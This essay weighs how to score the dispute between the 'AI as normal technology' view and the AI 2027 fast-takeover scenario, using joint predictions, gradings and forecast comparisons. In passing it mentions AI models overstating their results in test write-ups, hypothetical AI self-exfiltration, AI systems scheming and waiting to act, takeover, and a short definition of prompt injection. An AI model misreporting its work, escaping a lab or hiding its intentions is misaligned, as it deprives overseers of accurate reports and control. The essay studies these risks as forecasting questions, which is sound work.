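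The average shift matters because dramatic indicators are often improbable. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and would raise this to 60 per cent if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory by 2028. If she gives that event a 5 per cent chance, its absence should lower her estimate only to about 18 per cent, and the average shift is 4 percentage points. A less dramatic event with a 50 per cent chance, which would move her estimate to 30 per cent if it happened and 10 per cent if it didn't, produces an average shift of 10 points.

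Interviews may be a good way to find such questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk which events would change their estimates. The questions from these interviews were more informative than those from the usual methods, though the institute calls this initial evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in several attempts to agree on indicators. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they warn that effort put into prediction will be misdirected unless people get much better at measuring the present, because "we lack ways of resolving those predictions". They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would report when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field.

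They regard this level of capability as necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient, and they expect that reaching it will test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. That makes it a good starting point for a shared indicator. Suppose agents become able to do most legal work in 2028. The normal-technology camp would gain support if law firms still employed as many people on the same tasks five years later, and would lose some if agents had taken over most of the work within a year. The capability alone would be weaker evidence, because the normal-technology thesis is about what happens afterwards.

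### Outcomes that only one view anticipates

If the camps were incommensurable in Feyerabend's original sense, they could never forecast quite the same event, so they could not meet the first condition. In his example of Brownian motion, one theory gained support by predicting something its rival couldn't explain, which suggests a way around this problem.

An outcome that only one camp expects can therefore count towards the score, as long as both camps would recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor use American air traffic control as an example of an institution that better AI alone can't modernise. Suppose a company automated its research in 2028, and by 2030 its AI had designed a new air traffic system, persuaded the regulators and unions to accept it, and put it into service. Everyone could see the new system working, whatever they meant by "AGI". Alexander expects a superintelligence to get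 past obstacles like these, while the normal-technology account gives no reason to expect such an outcome.

One objection to scoring the predictions is that people can adjust a flexible view afterwards to fit any outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the regulators had finally chosen to act, since they write that human choices make radically different futures possible, "including AI 2027". If AI systems behave well for years, the fast-takeover camp can say that the systems are waiting, as Agent-5 did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend thought people could always protect a very general theory from direct refutation with ad hoc adjustments.

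Each camp would have to state beforehand what it rules out. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, only one of which can happen. A camp that can explain any of them after the fact is in effect giving each a probability near 1, but the ten probabilities must add up to 1. If it had to spread its probability evenly in advance, each outcome would get 0.1. A rival that gave 0.5 to the outcome that happened would then score better by a factor of five. This comparison is possible only if both camps give their probabilities before the outcome is known.

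Feyerabend thought that a theory's content includes the rival theories it excludes and the facts those rivals can explain. To state its own commitments, each camp could therefore go through the other's main text and mark the events it considers very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor have started to do this with their concession about strong AGI and their prediction about forecasting elections.

The fast-takeover camp could make a similar commitment about AI systems that seem to behave well. In *AI 2027*, almost everyone dies less than three years after an AI outdoes every human researcher. The camp could state how likely it thinks it is that AI will cause no catastrophe in the five years after such a system appears, if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If it said 0.3, the normal-technology camp said 0.9, and the five years passed safely, the odds would shift by a factor of three towards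 the normal-technology camp, even if somebody still suspected that the systems were waiting to act.

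## What have attempts to score the dispute found?

In July 2025, people from both camps met for a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none, though they disagreed sharply about the long run. Scoring the camps on the events of 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly tests forecasts that they shared.

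### Predictions that both camps signed

The joint statement in Asterisk, which grew out of that workshop, contains at least five predictions that people can check:

| Prediction | How firmly the six authors put it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches expert humans on every benchmark in three developers' 2025 reports by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | On course |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Not very surprising | Open until then |
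| Strong AGI doesn't arrive before 2029 | Probable | No longer common ground |
| AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Probable | Arguably wrong already |
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 | Probable | Holding so far |

The first two are worded so weakly that hardly any outcome could count as a miss. If AI had stalled in 2026, the claim that saturation was "possible" would still have been true.

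The benchmark prediction is nevertheless going well. One of the tests it names is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8 per cent in early 2025, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent using tools. The prediction's standard for saturation is how well an expert would do on questions in their own field, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

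If this prediction came true, it wouldn't favour either camp, because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, whatever happens to the benchmarks. *AI 2027* accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but by less, and treats a few tests of AI research skills as important evidence. The camps' forecasts do differ on how long AI will keep failing at simple errands. *AI 2027* expects developers to fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. It may take until 2035 to score these forecasts.

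The agreement about strong AGI has not lasted. The *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates later, to between 2030 and 2035, by the time they signed the joint statement, but they have since moved them earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. AI of that kind is very close to the joint statement's definition of strong AGI, so someone at the upper end of that range can no longer agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

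### Is a proof new science?

The prediction about scientific discovery has fared worst. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In the same month, Anthropic published an algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT that is faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. It reported that one of its models had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how quickly the work needed to multiply two large grids of numbers must grow as the grids get larger.

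Whether these results refute the prediction depends on what "independently" and "science" mean in it. Anthropic's model worked independently if that means needing no help after someone gives it a question. If a system must also choose the question, OpenAI's model did not work independently, because people drew up the list of problems. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat described, also from November, is a weaker example under either definition, because human researchers supplied the initial strategies.

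"Science" may or may not include mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for a speed limit is about knowledge that people can get only by experimenting on people or organisations, so proofs, which need no patients or laboratory and can be checked by computer, don't bear on it. The prediction failed more than two years early on the loosest reading of both words, and it still stands on the strictest.

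Both camps signed the prediction, so even if it has failed, that is little evidence about which of them is right. It may still be some evidence, because people who sign the same sentence can hold different probabilities. Suppose one signatory had given AI a 40 per cent chance of discovering new science by early 2029, and another had given it 5 per cent. Both could honestly sign a statement that it probably wouldn't happen, but if it did happen, the likelihood ratio would be eight to one in favour of the first. The *AI 2027* authors said that they agreed with this part of the statement "only barely", but the actual ratio can't be calculated because nobody recorded the signatories' probabilities.

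### The gradings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than the normal-technology essay because it contains dates and quantities, but it was never quite a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly. Nine months later, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained about newspaper articles implying that the team had been confident about 2027. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario would therefore match what most of the team expected.

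An early check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put progress about one month behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did a more systematic job on their own work. For each quantity, they estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario, so a pace of 0.5 means half as fast. The results varied:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
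|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. The figure depends on how the measures are combined. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they preferred to average by category. One measure also depends on which forecast it is compared with. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

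In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent because of new data. AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 per cent, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

These gradings test how well the fast-takeover camp can predict AI capabilities, computing power and company finances about a year ahead. They hardly test the normal-technology camp, which published no rival numbers and expects slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. They also don't cover the events the camps disagree about most, because AI doesn't take over the research and begin to scheme until 2027 in the scenario.

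The measure closest to the central dispute is how much AI speeds up AI research, and its results changed abruptly. The team has to estimate this speed-up because nobody can observe it directly. In February it was behind the scenario, mainly because the team had decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they first thought. It was still the weakest measure in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have become much more useful between August and November, but part of the change must come from using a different kind of estimate.

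### Better on machines than on people

Narayanan and Kapoor found that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 looks like", was much better on technology than on social effects, a pattern that other results have followed. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared when he wrote the essay.

The August 2026 review of *AI 2027* by its authors shows something similar. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged its companies' AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened. The fictional company OpenBrain is protected against elite criminal hackers, but the authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor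 choice.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also found a closer race than the scenario predicted, with the top American companies two months apart or less rather than three to nine. This could matter to the plot, because OpenBrain's managers can slow down only if nobody is about to overtake them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can foresee capabilities better than social effects therefore has some support, though the evidence is limited to two scenarios with the same lead author and five years of events. The pattern is also inconsistent, because one of the scenarios underestimated revenue, which depends on what customers decide to do.

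### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many of the forecasts he scored were his own. Some of the others came from a panel that included superforecasters, experts and members of the public.

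| Question | Forecast | Result | Whose claims it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Fast-takeover camp, on capabilities |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Fast-takeover camp, on capabilities |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 | Fast-takeover camp, on capabilities |
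| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Both, indirectly |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Normal-technology camp, on diffusion |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No | Neither, since both expected none so soon |

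(The task lengths are in human working time, so a three-hour task is one that takes a skilled person three hours.)

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If a leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months. The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

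He thinks he went wrong partly by misreading benchmark scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a score can barely change for a long time and then rise quickly.

Forecasters as a group have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different survey, about the end of 2025. Its median respondent expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. Respondents underestimated the result on a hacking test (62 per cent forecast, 82 actual) and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified (88 forecast, 81 actual). Results on several tests of mathematics and code are not independent of each other.

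Todd's results clearly favour people who expected fast progress in capabilities, and *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison. The comparison is a weaker test of the normal-technology view, because only two of its rows concern diffusion. The share of assisted work rose faster than most forecasters expected, but the miss was small, from 4 to 5.7 per cent, and the result was within Todd's own range. Revenue is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, whereas *AI 2027* had predicted $38 billion for the leading company. Customers wouldn't spend that much on something they weren't using, but the revenue could come from heavy use by programmers while little changes in hospitals, so it doesn't show that the later stages of diffusion have become faster.

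### An assistant that works out of the box

Narayanan has said fairly precisely what would change his mind. In an April 2025 conversation, Cotra asked him to suppose that a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026, worked out of the box, and could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He replied that this would significantly change his evaluation. When GPT-4 came out, people expected such agents within a week. Developers then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent. Narayanan would want to know how developers had overcome so many barriers so quickly.

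The assistants of 2025 didn't meet this condition. OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in July with an animation of it booking a trip, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that such products struggled to get widespread use, as they had predicted. The period Cotra named ends this month. Narayanan is in effect the judge, since the test is whether he would want to use the assistant. He presumably doesn't think any assistant has passed, because he and Kapoor restated their position in November 2026.

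Narayanan set a lower bar in the same answer, saying that it would matter if developers overcame all the barriers "even for one application". Coding is the obvious candidate. Usage of Anthropic's Claude Code grew more than tenfold in three months in 2025, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that coding agents had exploded in usefulness. Narayanan could reply with a distinction he had already drawn between tasks, based on how serious a mistake would be. A programmer can test code before anyone relies on it, which a traveller can't do with a non-refundable ticket. Whether coding counts as the one application depends on whether its barriers were ever as high as those he had in mind.

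Three other conditions from the conversation are about whether AI needs long experience of the real world:

- If training on games carried over to much more open-ended tasks, this would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".
- If a small team built an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, he would find it "super convincing", even if the agent was far too slow and expensive to sell.
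- The most convincing experiment would develop a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory. His examples included driving a car and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

These are better tests of the dispute than most benchmarks, because the fast-takeover camp expects such transfer and his account gives reasons to doubt it. They are also harder to run, because an outsider can't tell whether a model has transferred a skill without knowing what its developer trained it on, and Cotra pointed out that companies don't publish this.

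For the last condition, Cotra imagined a crystal ball that showed AI systems inside an AI company becoming team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR had something close to Cotra's crystal ball when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The assessment produced the estimate of doubled progress that changed the fast-takeover camp's forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that extra computing power did not explain the faster progress, tentatively attributed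 about 80 per cent of it to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, measured as a proportional change, its contribution is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the true acceleration is 1.4. Under their own model, a value of 1.7 was very unlikely this early, and 1.3 was less so.

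The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) stated only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of the evidence behind the estimate.

METR's figures measure how fast the models are improving, but Narayanan's condition was about deference to AI. A company can double its speed while people still lead every team and approve every purchase. The assessment gives him a reason to look closely at how far Anthropic's staff defer to AI, but it doesn't show the kind of deference he said would change his views.

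METR's finding is compatible with the weaker results of Epoch AI's October test, in which models tried to invent a training method. Apart from two newer models that did better but already knew of the method, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, with 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with the new idea by itself, while METR studied a company where researchers choose the problems and AI does much of the work. Even if AI is poor at coming up with ideas, it can still double the speed of skilled researchers by running their experiments sooner.

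How much this should change Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on the other condition they set in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, that recursive self-improvement is achieved. But if they are right that AI research will be automated gradually, nobody will be able to say when that condition was met. Narayanan's later phrase, "full" recursive self-improvement with no people in the loop, gives a clearer threshold, which Anthropic hasn't met.

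Companies have similar trouble with their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

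The joint statement has the same problem. In it, both sides expected research to speed up before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". The fast-takeover camp sees November's estimate as a reason to stop AI development at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor could regard a doubling on well-specified tasks as a speed-up that isn't dramatic.

### Should breakthroughs count?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a breakthrough in AI should not make anyone more sceptical of their views, because they predict slow effects on society, not slow progress in AI. In likelihood-ratio terms, they are claiming that their view makes a breakthrough as likely as the rival view does.

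This is fair for most of the results that Todd scored. They gave no low forecast for FrontierMath, and they signed a statement that most benchmarks would soon saturate. Apart from the shared sentence about science, they made no prediction about capabilities that the mathematics results of 2026 could contradict.

This isn't fair for every breakthrough, because Narayanan and Kapoor's view also includes claims about capabilities. Their guide says that the AI community is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and that more research problems remain than they had realised. Someone who believes this should give a low probability to AI doubling the pace of research within 14 months. The *AI 2027* team's model also gave it a low probability, under 4 per cent, but the score depends only on the ratio between the two sides' probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor would have said 1 per cent, the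 result favours the *AI 2027* team by up to four to one, even though it surprised both sides.

Narayanan's own conditions are also about capabilities. He said that a reliable agent built by a small team in a laboratory would be super convincing, and such an agent would be a technical breakthrough that hadn't yet affected society. So the guide's claim is too broad. A narrower version would fit everything else he has said: higher scores on tests with clear answers shouldn't count against him, but new reliability or transfer in messy tasks should.

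Even with the narrower version, most news about AI can't count against the main thesis. He and Kapoor accept that if capabilities can't refute the thesis, they can't support it either, so a disappointing model is no reason to adopt it.

### The missing indicators

The six authors ended their joint statement by calling for metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and said they were already working on some together. No joint set of metrics seems to have appeared in the 13 months since. In a comment on the statement, a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind.

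Each camp has meanwhile built its own indicators. The *AI 2027* team tracks how much AI speeds up programmers, how long a task it can complete and how much money the leading company earns. They extrapolate each measure to the date when AI could replace the company's programmers, and in August Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Kapoor's group is measuring open-ended research and the point at which agents become able to transform a field of work. The fast-takeover camp's indicators would detect an acceleration inside a company early, but they can't show whether courts or hospitals are changing. The normal-technology camp's indicators match its own thesis more closely, but they could miss a speed-up in narrow, well-specified research.

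Even a sensible indicator can lose its meaning as people adapt to it. Cotra mentioned a proposal by the writer Steve Newman to track what share of live problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, AI solves. But once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will give it every problem of that kind, leaving only the ones it can't solve. Narayanan would rather not rely on any single number. He suggested that each side propose several indicators and that people then judge which worldview fits the results better.

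The fast-takeover camp's new forecasts provide a test between the two camps, which the CSET workshop couldn't find. If AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will outperform AI in many jobs for 50 years will have failed almost at once. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence will favour their camp more modestly. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably have put the chance of its not arriving near 100 per cent, while a forecaster who gave it a 65 per cent chance of arriving put that chance at 35 per cent. The odds would therefore shift in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour by a factor of almost three. For a forecaster who gave it a 35 per cent chance of arriving, the factor is about 1.5.

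The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland is calling for a pause as soon as possible, and if one happens, the forecast can't be scored.
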